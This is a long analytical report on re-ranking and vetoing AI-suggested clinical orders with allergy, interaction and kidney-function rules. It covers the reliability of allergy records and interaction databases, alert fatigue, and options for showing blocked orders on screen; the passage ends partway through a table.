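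VerClin excludes a guideline if the evidence proves that the patient meets one of its exclusion criteria, even when the rest of the guideline fits. If the evidence about a criterion conflicts, the guideline is left unresolved, but if it is unknown whether the patient meets the criterion, the guideline is not blocked. Letting unknowns through may be reasonable for written advice, but it is riskier for a drug order that a doctor can sign with a click. OG-Rank's training prompt instead tells the model to answer no when essential safety information is missing. However, if the same information is missing for every drug on the list, all the scores may fall and the ranking may barely change.

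Strict logic can leave a lot undecided when the facts come from free text. VerClin uses a language model to assess the unknown conditions that could affect a result, based on quoted evidence from the case, and then reruns the logic. Without this step, its score on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' chats with AI, fell from 74.2 to 65.6. A hospital could use the same method to recognise an allergy in the remark "those pills made my throat close up". But some of the facts the rules depend on then come from a model that can make mistakes.

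Fan and colleagues report that on two benchmarks, VerClin scored 4.7 and 4.5 points higher than a model given the five most relevant guidelines as plain text, and that the two tied on a third. The researchers had corrected VerClin using its failures on these benchmarks, so the results probably overstate how well it would do on new cases. A language model writes VerClin's final answer, and nothing checks whether that answer follows the guidelines, so for orders it is safer to apply the rules last.

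### Penalties instead of vetoes

Software could also subtract points from incompatible orders instead of removing them. Suppose each drug in the example with a veto or demotion loses 0.2. Amoxicillin-clavulanate falls from 0.81 to 0.61, still well above fosfomycin at 0.41. Amoxicillin-clavulanate, the drug most likely to cause another anaphylactic reaction, is now second of the three orders on the screen, after the urine culture and before trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

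A penalty P moves every incompatible order below every compatible one only if

P > highest incompatible score − lowest compatible score

In the example, the penalty P has to exceed 0.40. A penalty above 1 would always work for scores between 0 and 1. JEDA's cosine similarities can range from −1 to 1, so they would need a penalty above 2 to guarantee the same. OG-Rank's log-odds have no upper limit, so no fixed penalty is guaranteed to work. Sorting by outcome first avoids the problem and needs no adjustment when the hospital changes models.

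Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *CLIN-LLM*, combine accuracy and safety in a formula of this kind:

score = λ × similarity + (1 − λ) × (1 − interaction risk − antibiotic violation)

Similarity measures how closely a treatment written by the model matches a reference answer, and λ sets how much similarity counts relative to safety. With λ at 0.7, a treatment with a similarity of 0.90 and an interaction risk of 0.5 scores 0.78. A treatment with no safety problem but a similarity of 0.65 scores 0.755, so the riskier treatment ranks higher.

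The formula grades text rather than ranking orders. It has no term for allergies, and it cannot run during a consultation because it needs a reference answer. In CLIN-LLM, separate rules handle safety by revising or flagging treatments after the model generates them. Hasan and colleagues report that CLIN-LLM made 67% fewer unsafe antibiotic suggestions than GPT-5. However, CLIN-LLM also used a different model and retrieved past medical dialogues, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

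Score penalties and bonuses are suitable for preferences. For example, a hospital could slightly raise the scores of a clinician's favourite orders, as long as this only changes the ranking within a group and cannot lift a demoted drug above a compatible one.

### Rejecting an answer and trying again

A system that generates one answer at a time can reject an unsafe answer and ask the model for another. *Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model for Automatic Pediatric Dental Record Understanding* (Han, Ge and Li, 2025) describes a system that does this for antibiotics in children's dentistry. The software scores each proposed drug for dose, allergy and interactions, and rejects it if the weighted sum of the three scores is below a threshold.

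A weighted total can hide a serious failure. If the grades run from 0 to 1 and count equally, a drug with the right dose and no interactions scores 0.67 even if the child is allergic to it, so it would pass a threshold of 0.6. An allergy alone guarantees rejection only if the threshold is higher than the maximum combined score from the other two grades. Han and colleagues do not state their weights or threshold.

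In their tests, 4.2% of the full system's recommendations violated a contraindication, compared with 5.8% without the safety module and 8.3% without the database of dental and drug knowledge. The safety module therefore helped, but the database helped more. Some of the remaining errors may come from missing essential patient information, which the researchers acknowledge the system has limited ability to notice and ask for.

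Regeneration also takes an unpredictable amount of time, because the model may propose the same drug again or another unsuitable one. A candidate list already contains the next option.

### Teaching the model to be safe

Developers can also try to train the model itself to avoid dangerous orders. In *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a system called FLAME to recommend drug lists for hospital patients. In the first stage, the model learned from past prescriptions to judge each drug separately. It ended up combining interacting drugs about as often as doctors did, with known interactions in 13.36% of the drug pairs in its lists and 13.69% of those in the real prescriptions.

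FLAME's second stage adds and removes drugs to improve the list as a whole. Its training rewards lists that match the real prescription and penalizes drug interactions. A higher penalty produces fewer interactions but tends to reduce the match with what doctors prescribed. Changing the penalty requires retraining the model, whereas a pharmacist can change a rule and have it apply to the next patient.

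FLAME's figures also suggest that vetoing every known interaction would make it very hard for a hospital to treat its sickest patients. The patients in the study received about 23 drugs on average. A list of 23 drugs contains 253 pairs, and at a rate of 13.69%, about 35 of them would interact.

In OG-Rank's training, what Singh and colleagues call a hard veto works more like a penalty. GPT-5 gives each answer five grades, each from −3 to 3. The decision grade has a weight of 3, safety 2, and the other three 1.5 each, so a perfect answer earns 28.5 points. An answer with a catastrophic safety failure and otherwise perfect grades still earns 16.5 points, more than the 10.5 for a safe answer with the lowest decision grade and otherwise perfect grades.

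Training compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above their average, so it could reinforce the dangerous answer in such a case. This should be uncommon, because the decision and clinical grades also include safety questions, where a dangerous answer would usually lose points too. Even so, safety training only makes a bad suggestion less likely. A hospital can use it alongside vetoes, and it can help with hazards that no rule covers, such as an allergy that the patient mentions but nobody has recorded.

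### What filtering can do to Recall@1

Rules can raise Recall@1, as Singh and colleagues expect, only by clearing the way for a signed order that is already on the list. If the signed order is in fourth place, the rules have to remove or demote all three orders above it and leave it alone. The rules do damage when the signed order was already first and they remove it, or demote it below another order. For N cases,

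new Recall@1 = old Recall@1 + (gains − losses) ÷ N

Out of 1,000 queries, JEDA ranks the signed order first in about 280, ranks it second to twentieth in 630, and leaves it out of the top 20 in 90. If the rules move the signed order into first place in 50 of the 630 cases and displace it from first place in 12 of the 280, recall@1 rises from 28% to 31.8%. Re-ranking these 20 candidates cannot raise recall@1 above 91%, because the signed order is absent from the other 9% of lists.

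Most of the gains will come from signed orders that were already near the top. If the rules removed each wrong order independently with a probability of 20%, a signed order in second place would move to first 20% of the time, but one in fifth place would do so only 0.16% of the time. Real rules do not remove orders independently, since a penicillin allergy rules out every penicillin at once, but the signed order still cannot reach first place if any order above it passes the rules.

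Patient safety rules may therefore improve Recall@1 only slightly, because they rarely distinguish between the close variants that JEDA confuses. A contrast allergy would decide between an MRI with contrast and one without for a few patients, but both scans are safe for most, so the rules would not rank one above the other. Rules about the department or formulary could distinguish between variants more often.

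Recall@1 also doesn't measure some of the damage a rule can do. If a rule wrongly removes the signed order from fourth place, the doctor can no longer find that order on the list. Recall@1 would stay the same, but Recall@20 would fall.

The choice of model can also depend on whether rules will filter its suggestions. Singh and colleagues trained JEDA with several values of the constant τ. With τ at 0.1, the model ranked the signed order first in 30.9% of cases, compared with 28.0% at 0.05. They still suggest 0.05 when rules will follow, because it leaves wider gaps between different orders. This advice is a guess, because the two versions found almost the same share of signed orders in their first 20 suggestions and neither was tested with patient rules.

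### JEDA's restricted-pool experiment

The closest either Oracle Health paper comes to testing filtering is an experiment in which JEDA searched only the orders available for a particular encounter instead of the whole catalogue. Singh and colleagues did this to imitate the limits set by the department, the formulary and the clinician's preferences. They tested 1,316 queries and measured the results for all of them and for only those whose signed order was in the restricted pool.

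| Signed order appears in | Whole catalogue | Restricted pool, all queries | Restricted pool, signed order present |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 28% | 43.3% | 49.3% |
| First 5 | 66% | 75.8% | 86.3% |
| First 10 | 82% | 81.6% | 92.9% |
| First 20 | 91% | 84.5% | 96.2% |

Restricting the pool raised Recall@1 by about 15 points. For queries that contained only passages from the conversation, it rose from 22.5% to 35.0%. The smaller pool barely helped PubMedBERT, JEDA's starting point, which went from 8.0% to 8.4%.

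The restriction also excluded the right answer in 160 of the 1,316 queries (12%). These queries covered 40 orders, each worded four ways. Clinicians had signed all 40, so the pool was too narrow. As a result, the restricted search found fewer signed orders in its top 20 results than the unrestricted search, although it ranked more of them first.

This is a good reason to demote orders rather than veto them when a limit is based on convenience or habit. If the software had ranked the orders outside the pool below those inside it, Recall@1 would have been at least as high, and a doctor could still have found the missing 40 further down a long enough list. Vetoes are better kept for orders that would harm the patient or that the hospital cannot supply.

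The experiment did not test allergy rules. Singh and colleagues describe the pools in terms of the encounter and do not mention restricting them by allergies, medications or laboratory results. They also measured only how often the model found the signed order. An allergy rule succeeds when it keeps a dangerous drug off the screen, which Recall@1 may not capture. For example, if the signed order is third and a rule removes a penicillin from first place, the signed order moves up to second and Recall@1 does not change, although the rule may have prevented a serious reaction.

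### Why a repeatable rule can still be wrong

Deterministic re-ranking always gives the same list for the same inputs, but that list can still be wrong. *Nitrofurantoin now contraindicated in most patients with an estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2014), a British government safety notice, set the minimum eGFR for the drug at 45. Poorly functioning kidneys pass less of the drug into the urine, so it works less well there and causes more side effects. New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe (2020), gives similar reasons but sets the minimum at 60. For a patient with an eGFR of 52, software following the British limit would always allow nitrofurantoin, while software following New Zealand's would always block it.

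The EMA and FDA texts on amoxicillin-clavulanate also differ. The EMA rules the drug out after any allergic reaction to a penicillin, while the FDA does so only after a serious one. A rule copied from the EMA text would therefore veto the drug for a patient who once had a mild allergic rash from a penicillin, but a rule copied from the FDA text would not. If the record does not give the severity of the reaction, the FDA rule returns unknown, while the EMA rule still returns true.

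The inputs can also change. JEDA searches using the last few turns of conversation, so a remark about the patient's holiday can alter the candidates before the rules run. A rule that accepts only kidney tests from the past three months may return a different result tomorrow, so the date is also an input and should be logged.

An error in a rule affects every patient the rule covers. If someone types 54 instead of 45 as the minimum eGFR for nitrofurantoin, the software will wrongly veto the drug for everyone with an eGFR from 45 to 53. But a consistent error is easier to trace than an occasional one. Once a pharmacist has fixed the number, the hospital can rerun its logged lists under the corrected rule and find every patient whose suggestions would have been different.

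## How reliable are the allergy and medication rules?

Allergy and medication rules rely on what people have entered in the patient's record and on medical knowledge that changes. The table shows the data each common type of rule needs, with an example of a mistake in each direction.

| Rule | Patient data it needs | It may block a suitable order because | It may allow an unsuitable order because |
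|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy and cross-reactivity | The substance, the reaction and its severity | The entry describes a side effect | Someone typed the drug's name as free text |
| Drug interactions | Every drug the patient takes | The list still includes a drug the patient has stopped | The list omits a drug from another clinic |
| Duplicate therapy | Current drugs and unsigned orders, by ingredient and class | The doctor is replacing one drug with another in the same class | The first drug is missing from the list |
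| Kidney function and dose | A recent kidney test, age, weight and the proposed dose | The last test predates the patient's recovery | Kidney function has fallen since the last test |
| Pregnancy | Pregnancy status and stage | The record still shows a pregnancy that has ended | The patient does not yet know she is pregnant |
| Anticoagulation | The blood thinner, its last dose and clotting tests | A short course after surgery has ended but remains on the list | A separate clinic manages the patient's warfarin |
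| Implanted devices | The make and model of the device and its leads | The record says "pacemaker" but omits that the model allows MRI | Another hospital implanted the device |
| Formulary | The patient's insurer and the hospital's current stock | A shortage has ended but the list has not changed | The drug ran out this morning |

Several of these rules depend on the medication list. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) examined 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates and found an average of nine drugs on each. For a patient taking nine drugs, software has to check a newly suggested one against all nine. If the list omits one of them, such as warfarin, the software checks only eight pairs and misses any interaction with the omitted drug.

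Medication lists often omit drugs that patients buy without a prescription. A patient with heart failure may mention during the consultation that he takes ibuprofen for his knee. Listening software will transcribe the remark, but the interaction rule cannot use it until someone adds ibuprofen to the list.

Kidney rules can miss a sudden kidney injury because creatinine, the blood marker behind most eGFR results, can take a day or more to rise. The latest result may therefore look normal when the kidneys are already failing. Many dose limits use creatinine clearance, an older estimate that takes weight into account and can differ considerably from eGFR in very small or very large patients.

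### From a recorded allergy to a blocked drug

Suppose a patient tells a nurse that Augmentin, a brand of amoxicillin-clavulanate, once gave her a rash. A year later, the model suggests amoxicillin capsules. An allergy check might work as follows.

1. The nurse selects Augmentin from a list. RxNorm, the American drug vocabulary, has separate codes for products and ingredients. Technical documentation from the software company Health Samurai tells hospitals to convert a product code to its ingredient before storing it as an allergy, so Augmentin becomes amoxicillin-clavulanate. If the patient had said only "penicillin", the entry would have a code for the whole class from SNOMED CT, an international medical vocabulary.
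2. The nurse adds the reaction. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, a standard for exchanging American health records, uses SNOMED CT codes for reactions such as a rash.
3. When the model suggests the capsules, the software converts that order to its ingredient, amoxicillin.
4. The software compares the ingredients and then their classes. Both drugs are penicillins, so the rule finds a match.
5. If the model had suggested cefalexin, which belongs to a different class (the cephalosporins), the software would check a list of drug groups that may cause the same allergic reaction. This is called cross-reactivity.
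6. The rule uses the type of match and the recorded reaction to choose a veto, demotion or flag.

SNOMED International's *Allergy Implementation Guide* recommends recording the substance instead of the product where possible, because SNOMED CT groups substances by chemical structure and decision support can use those groups. Combination drugs are an exception. If a patient gets a rash after taking a combination that contains clavulanate, the clavulanate may be the cause, so the guide advises recording the allergy against the combination until a test identifies the ingredient responsible.

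Most allergy warnings depend on the later steps. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analysed all 101,492 allergy warnings that prescribers received in 2023 at a large Alabama hospital that uses an Oracle health record. Only 9.7% were for the same drug as the recorded allergy, while 65.8% were for a different drug in the same class and 24.5% for possible cross-reactivity between classes.

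One of the cross-reactivity examples is a warning about furosemide for a patient with a recorded allergy to Bactrim, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Both drugs contain a sulfonamide group but are otherwise quite different. Clinicians overrode 99.5% of the warnings about diuretics, the class that includes furosemide. If the hospital turned this warning into a veto, the system would no longer suggest furosemide for a heart failure patient with a Bactrim allergy.

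### How the allergy check goes wrong

Allergy checks can fail when staff enter a substance as free text. Foreman, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Categorization of adverse drug reactions in electronic health records*, examined 27,314 reactions recorded at three South Australian hospitals between 2013 and 2015. In 974 of them, including 87 that involved drugs, staff had chosen "other" and typed the substance's name, so the software could not check new orders against it. Most of these substances were on the list, but staff had misspelled them or used everyday terms such as "X-ray dye".

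A patient with an "X-ray dye" entry could therefore be offered a CT scan with contrast without any warning. The rule would also treat the allergy list as complete because it is not blank. A safer rule would return "unknown" whenever the list contains an entry that the software cannot match to a code.

An intolerance recorded as an allergy has the opposite effect. An allergy involves the immune system, whereas an intolerance is an unwanted effect such as nausea from codeine. Foreman and colleagues found 3,705 reactions that were clearly intolerances, but staff had classified only 1,671 of them (45%) correctly. One reason was that the form defaulted to "allergy", and staff had to change this before they could see the list of intolerances.

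This confusion affects opioids most. Foreman and colleagues set aside opioid reactions that could have been allergic and found that staff had recorded 2,936 of the remaining 4,045 as allergies. In the Alabama study, opioids accounted for 59% of allergy warnings. If codeine once made a patient sick and staff recorded this as an allergy, a class veto could remove morphine from the suggestions when she is in severe pain.

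Even an accurate allergy entry can produce a bad veto if the class rule is out of date. Penicillins and cephalosporins share a chemical structure called the beta-lactam ring, and doctors long assumed that an allergy to one could mean an allergy to the other. More recent research suggests that a side chain attached to the ring is a major trigger. Cefalexin's side chain closely resembles amoxicillin's, so the cefalexin veto in the urinary infection example may still be justified. Cefazolin, a cephalosporin that surgeons commonly use to prevent wound infections, has a side chain unlike that of any common penicillin. A rule that treats all cephalosporins alike would block cefazolin too, with less reason.

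In December 2017, the American health system Kaiser Permanente removed its warning against cephalosporins for patients with penicillin allergy in Southern California, but kept it in Northern California. *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use* (Macy, McCormick and colleagues, 2021) compared the two regions using records of 4,206,480 patients who had received antibiotics. Among patients with a recorded penicillin allergy, cephalosporins rose from 17.9% to 27.0% of antibiotic courses in Southern California and from 15.3% to 16.2% in Northern California.

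The additional prescribing did not detectably increase allergic reactions. The difference in anaphylaxis was not statistically significant, and in Southern California, new cephalosporin allergies followed 1.0% of cephalosporin courses before the change and 0.9% after. Removing the warning did not measurably reduce treatment failure either, so although the warning changed prescribing, the study does not show that it made patients sicker.

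In *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts*, Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues (2026) studied 235 patients with a history of serious reactions, 154 of whom had a record of anaphylaxis. The patients were treated at three hospitals in Rochester, New York, and all had a condition or operation for which a cephalosporin was a first choice. After the hospitals removed the cross-reactivity warning, the share who received a cephalosporin rose from 27% to 67%, and fewer patients received vancomycin or clindamycin instead.

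None of the 110 patients who received a cephalosporin before or after the change had a recorded allergic reaction to it. With a group that small, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The hospitals updated their guidelines and trained staff at the same time, so removing the warning may explain only part of the change in prescribing.

### Most penicillin allergy labels are wrong

In an October 2025 review, Molloy, Yan and colleagues (*Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling*) report that up to about 12% of patients have a penicillin allergy in their record, but more than 95% of them can take penicillin without a reaction. Many acquired the label as small children (the median age was 1.3 years in one study of children with such labels). Some never had an allergy, and others lost it over time.

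Hospitals can test these labels and remove the false ones, a process called delabelling. A systematic review from November 2025, *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling*, includes a Chinese study in which 335 of 372 patients (90%) had the label removed after skin tests and a trial dose. In an American study, 163 of 186 patients (88%) tolerated a trial dose without skin tests. Patients at the highest risk often do not receive a trial dose, so these figures do not apply to everyone with a label.

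A few allergy labels are correct. In *PEN-DEL* (2026), a hospital project for older patients, staff removed the label from 24 of 34 eligible patients. One of the 24 later developed an extensive itchy rash, and staff restored the label. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* (August 2026) followed 223 patients with recorded drug allergies. Only four received the drug again, but one went into anaphylactic shock.

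An incorrect allergy label may stay on a patient's record or return after staff remove it. Molloy and colleagues cite a study in which 28% of patients who had passed a trial dose still had the label. In other studies, 6.6% to 7.5% of patients got the label back after its removal, sometimes because another health system's records still contained it.

A patient's earlier treatment can also help identify false warnings. In 70% of the Alabama warnings, the patient had already received the suggested drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could suppress many of these warnings. However, a record that a drug was given does not prove that the patient tolerated it, so the rule should also check for a later reaction. SNOMED International's guide allows a narrower correction, in which the record keeps the penicillin allergy but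 notes that the patient tolerates amoxicillin.

### Interaction databases disagree

Hospitals usually buy their interaction rules from a commercial database, and the choice of database greatly affects which orders the rules would block. Shareef and colleagues checked their 130 prescriptions against Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together, the databases listed 1,143 interacting drug pairs, but only 107 (9%) appeared in all three, and just 39 of those 107 had the same severity rating in each. For example, the combination of the blood thinner apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac was rated major in Micromedex, moderate in Drugs.com and minor in Lexicomp.

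A Swiss comparison had similar results. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (2024) found 2,496 interactions involving six blood thinners, but only 330 (13%) appeared in all three databases it compared. Shareef and colleagues suggest that databases differ because their editors assess the evidence differently, disagree about which interactions matter and update entries at different rates.

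Most databases rank interactions by severity, or how much harm they could do. Micromedex has four levels: contraindicated, major, moderate and minor. Lexicomp also has a risk rating for what the clinician should do, where X means avoid the combination, D means consider changing the treatment, and C means monitor the patient. The distinction matters because doctors can manage some dangerous interactions safely. A patient on warfarin may be able to take an interacting antibiotic if someone checks the patient's clotting more often and adjusts the dose.

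Micromedex flagged 766 interactions in the Emirati prescriptions and rated 343 of them major. It recommended avoiding the combination or replacing a drug in only 30 cases, and monitoring in 508. A hospital that vetoed every major interaction would therefore block at least 313 combinations that Micromedex did not recommend avoiding or changing. The recommended action is a better basis for a veto than severity alone.

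The number of vetoes would also depend heavily on the database. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (2022) checked the same patients' drugs against three sources. Stockley's flagged 706 interactions and rated 264 of them as severe, while MediQ flagged 1,161 and rated only 10 as severe. MediQ rated 110 of Stockley's severe interactions as mild.

Databases may agree much better on the most dangerous drug combinations. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (2015) checked an expert list of high-severity interactions against Multum, the commercial database that the Alabama hospital uses. Multum contained 328 of the interactions (91%), rating 302 as major and 26 as moderate. A hospital could therefore start with a short expert list for its vetoes and use the rest of the database for flags.

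### How many overridden warnings were irrelevant?

Clinicians override most medication warnings, but the overrides alone do not show that the warnings were wrong. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending partly on the type of warning. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reports these findings in *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, its review of research published up to April 2023.

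A doctor may be right to override a relevant warning, for example because they already know about the interaction and plan to monitor the patient, or because there is no reasonable alternative. The positive predictive value, the share of warnings that were clinically relevant, is therefore a more direct measure than the override rate. AHRQ reports that it ranged from 8% to 83% in a review of 17 studies. Sensitivity, the share of real problems that triggered a warning, ranged from 38% to 91%.

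Warnings based on more patient data, such as laboratory results and other illnesses, tended to be more relevant. AHRQ also describes a study that ran two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that tailored its warnings to each patient's record gave 93% fewer warnings and detected more of the real problems.

The reasons clinicians give for overriding warnings are less informative. In Alabama, clinicians overrode 98.9% of allergy warnings but said that the allergy information was incorrect in only 0.4% of overrides. Doctors there told researchers that they often choose a meaningless reason because false warnings are so common. Clinicians overrode warnings about life-threatening reactions almost as often (98.5%), which suggests alert fatigue as well as irrelevant warnings.

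Little evidence exists on patient outcomes. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, reviewed 69 papers and found only one that specifically measured them. In that study, overridden allergy warnings seldom led to harm. However, Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs. The findings are compatible, because most overrides may be safe while a minority are dangerous.

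### Fewer errors, less certain effects on harm

A medication error is a preventable mistake that could harm a patient, whether or not it does. An adverse drug event is an injury from a drug, and many are not preventable. By one estimate in the AHRQ review, 1.7% of prescriptions from American pharmacies contain an error, but only about 0.1% contain a clinically important one. Decision support could therefore prevent many errors with little effect on injuries.

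AHRQ concludes with moderate confidence that order entry with medication decision support reduces errors, and with low confidence that it reduces adverse drug events. The table shows some of the pooled results behind these conclusions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first option in each comparison is favoured by a ratio below 1 for errors and adverse events, and by a ratio above 1 for suitable prescribing.

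| Comparison | Errors or suitable prescribing | Adverse drug events |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry with decision support vs usual care | Errors: 0.74 (0.31–1.79) | 0.24 (0.04–1.50) |
| Improved vs standard decision support | Errors: 0.85 (0.74–0.97) | 0.82 (0.71–0.94) |
| Warnings based on laboratory results vs none | Suitable drug and dose: 1.48 (1.27–1.74) | 0.69 (0.46–1.03) |

The evidence in the first row is weak because it comes from only two studies, and its interval for errors allows for both a large reduction and a large increase. AHRQ's moderate rating depends more on the direction of the findings across many reviews than on the size of the effect. Most of the underlying studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced a system, so other changes at the same time may explain part of the improvement. Five such studies in another review found no significant effect on patient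 harm (ratio 1.22, interval 0.18 to 8.38).

The second row is the strongest, but the "improved" systems included barcode scanning and closer pharmacist supervision as well as better rules. The third row shows the difference between errors and harm most clearly. Laboratory warnings led doctors to choose more suitable drugs and doses, but the reduction in injuries could have been due to chance.

This evidence also applies only indirectly to AI suggestions. The studies mostly tested warnings that clinicians could override, so clinicians could correct the rule's mistakes. Even a rule that works well as a warning may do more harm if it is used to veto suggestions.

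### When is a veto worth the risk?

A doctor can override a false warning with a click, but a false veto may remove the best treatment from the list, leaving the doctor to think of it unaided. False warnings can also do harm when doctors obey them, as they apparently often did with the cephalosporin warnings in California and Rochester. But the hospital can at least see from frequent overrides that a warning may be faulty. A veto produces no overrides, so a faulty one is harder to notice.

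A simple calculation shows when a veto is justified. Let p be the probability that the order would harm the patient, H the harm it would then do, and C the cost of using the next-best treatment when the order would have been safe. Compared with showing the order and having the doctor sign it, a veto does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If 5% of patients with a penicillin label would react, H must be more than 19 times C to justify withholding the drug. Withholding penicillin might pass this test for a patient who once had anaphylaxis and has an infection that another antibiotic treats equally well, because H is very large and C is close to zero. Withholding cefazolin before surgery would often fail it, because the risk of a cross-reaction is very low and Zimmer and colleagues cite evidence that the alternatives are less effective and cause more side effects.

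The calculation assumes that the doctor would sign the order if it appeared. A careful doctor might reject it, which would reduce the benefit of a veto, but the Alabama figures suggest that a warning alone would often fail to stop a dangerous order. AHRQ describes two randomised trials of warnings about drugs that should not be combined with warfarin, in which ordinary warnings did not work but a near-hard stop reduced the odds of the combination by 88%. The case for a strict rule is strongest when the harm is severe, the evidence is good and a suitable alternative exists.

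Weaker rules are better suited to demoting or flagging an order. These include most class matches, interactions that doctors can manage by monitoring, and allergies whose only recorded reaction is nausea. BJC HealthCare, a hospital group based in St. Louis, made a similar distinction in 2021, when it suppressed the cephalosporin warning only for patients whose recorded reaction to penicillin was not serious (Russell, Krekel and colleagues, 2023, *Suppressing the Penicillin-Cephalosporin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert*).

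A rule that vetoes an order only after a severe reaction needs a record of how severe the reaction was, and many records lack one. In the August 2026 study of 223 patients, the severity was unknown in 91% of hospital records. Molloy and colleagues report that 30% to 50% of allergy labels lack enough information to judge the patient's risk. The rule would return "unknown" for many of these patients, so the hospital may need to improve its allergy records before relying on it. One team described in the review corrected more than 130,000 high-risk allergy labels, over 50,000 of them automatically.

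## How should suggestions, and blocked suggestions, appear on screen?

A rule can return the right result and still fail if the doctor misreads the screen. A hospital has to decide how many suggestions to show, how much of each order to spell out, and what to do with orders the rules reject. These choices have a large effect on alert fatigue, which Singh and colleagues encourage hospitals to monitor once the software is in use.

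### Suggestions in simulated emergencies

Between October 2018 and December 2019, Stanford researchers tested how doctors would use machine-learned suggestions (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020, *OrderRex clinical user testing*). They gave 43 physicians five simulated hospital cases, including bacterial meningitis and a blood clot in the lung. Each physician had suggestions for three randomly chosen cases but not for the other two. Ordinary search and the hospital's order sets were available for all five.

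The recommender predates the language models in current products. It worked like an online shop's "customers also bought" feature, using hospital records from 2009 to 2014 to learn which orders tended to occur together. The screen showed two lists of ten orders each. "Common Orders" showed the most likely next orders, and "Related Orders" showed orders that were less likely but more characteristic of similar cases. Both lists changed each time the physician added an order.

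Physicians used the suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases where they were available. A panel of four doctors scored every order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate), and the average score was about the same with and without suggestions (difference −0.11, 95% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.20). With suggestions, physicians placed 9% more orders and made 10% fewer clicks, but did not finish detectably faster. In a survey afterwards, 96% agreed that the system would be useful in their job.

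The simulation was a weak test of dangerous suggestions because one of the five cases had no possible order that the panel considered harmful, and another had only one. It is also unclear whether the extra orders were useful. Physicians placed about 8% more orders with positive scores, but the interval narrowly included no difference.

Published figures from live systems in 2026 also don't show whether the orders were appropriate. HealthTech (2026) reports that orders increased at Penn Medicine alongside its use of listening software, and raises the possibility that clinicians are being more thorough. Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence’s AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade* covers 14 kinds of AI draft in their first week and gives no separate figure for clinical orders. According to TechTarget, Epic's early figures for AI Charting measure time saved, including about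 26% less after-hours documentation.

*Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering* reports a randomised trial of suggestions in live care, though the suggestions were fixed lists written from guidelines. Two groups of Belgian general practitioners entered the patient's complaint or chronic condition before ordering tests. Only one group then received a list of suggested tests, which they could change before confirming, so the trial isolated the effect of the suggestions. The suggestions made test ordering more appropriate without increasing diagnostic errors.

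### Starting from the patient's problem

The same approach can work for drugs. Garabedian, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems*, built a screen where the clinician first chooses the problem, such as gout, and then sees suggested drugs in green, alternatives in yellow and drugs not recommended in red. The lists take account of guidelines, insurance coverage, allergies, kidney function and other drugs. When the clinician picks a drug, the screen fills in most of the order, including a dose and frequency suited to the problem and the patient.

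Thirty-two clinicians each completed four of eight scenarios with the prototype and the other four with their usual commercial system, made by Epic or Cerner (now Oracle Health). Two pharmacists checked the orders without knowing which system the clinicians had used.

| Measure | Prototype | Commercial systems |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with an error | 5.5% (7 of 128) | 29.7% (38 of 128) |
| Average time per scenario | 1.8 minutes | 3.4 and 2.9 minutes |
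| Average clicks per scenario | 19 | 47 and 38 |

The clinicians had years of experience with their own systems but only a two-minute demonstration of the prototype. They also looked up outside references about half as often when using the prototype.

However, the researchers had built the drug lists for the same test patients, so the prototype had a good answer for every scenario, which may not be true of an AI-generated list. The study also can't separate the effect of the coloured lists from that of the prefilled details. The errors included wrong doses, routes, frequencies and durations, which suggests that the prefilled details accounted for much of the effect.

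### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many warnings pay less attention to them, a problem called alert fatigue. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes it as a loss of sensitivity to important warnings as well as trivial ones. Masud and colleagues add that overriding warnings can become automatic, so clinicians miss the true ones among the false.

Suppose a doctor sees 40 warnings a week and only two matter. Dismissing all 40 would be right 95% of the time. The two mistakes may cause no harm, or cause it days later on another ward, so the doctor gets little feedback that would break the habit.

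Suggestions can cause a similar problem without interrupting anyone, because doctors will stop reading a list if most of it is irrelevant. Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, warned in the Becker's Hospital Review article *CIOs weigh opportunity and risk of embedded EHR AI* that noisy or inconsistent AI "can quietly undermine trust".

If software suggests an unsuitable drug and then warns against it, the doctor sees a warning they might never have triggered alone. Applying the rules before the list appears avoids this. Garabedian and colleagues expect that lists that already account for allergies and other contraindications could reduce later warnings, but they did not measure this.

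### Four ways to treat an incompatible order

In the urinary infection example, the model suggests trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient taking warfarin, a combination that makes bleeding more likely. The screen could treat that suggestion in four ways.

| Treatment | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Hide it | Nothing, and the next compatible order takes its place |
| List it as blocked | The drug's name and "not suggested: patient takes warfarin", with no button to add it |
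| Move it down with a flag | The drug below all compatible orders, with a note about warfarin |
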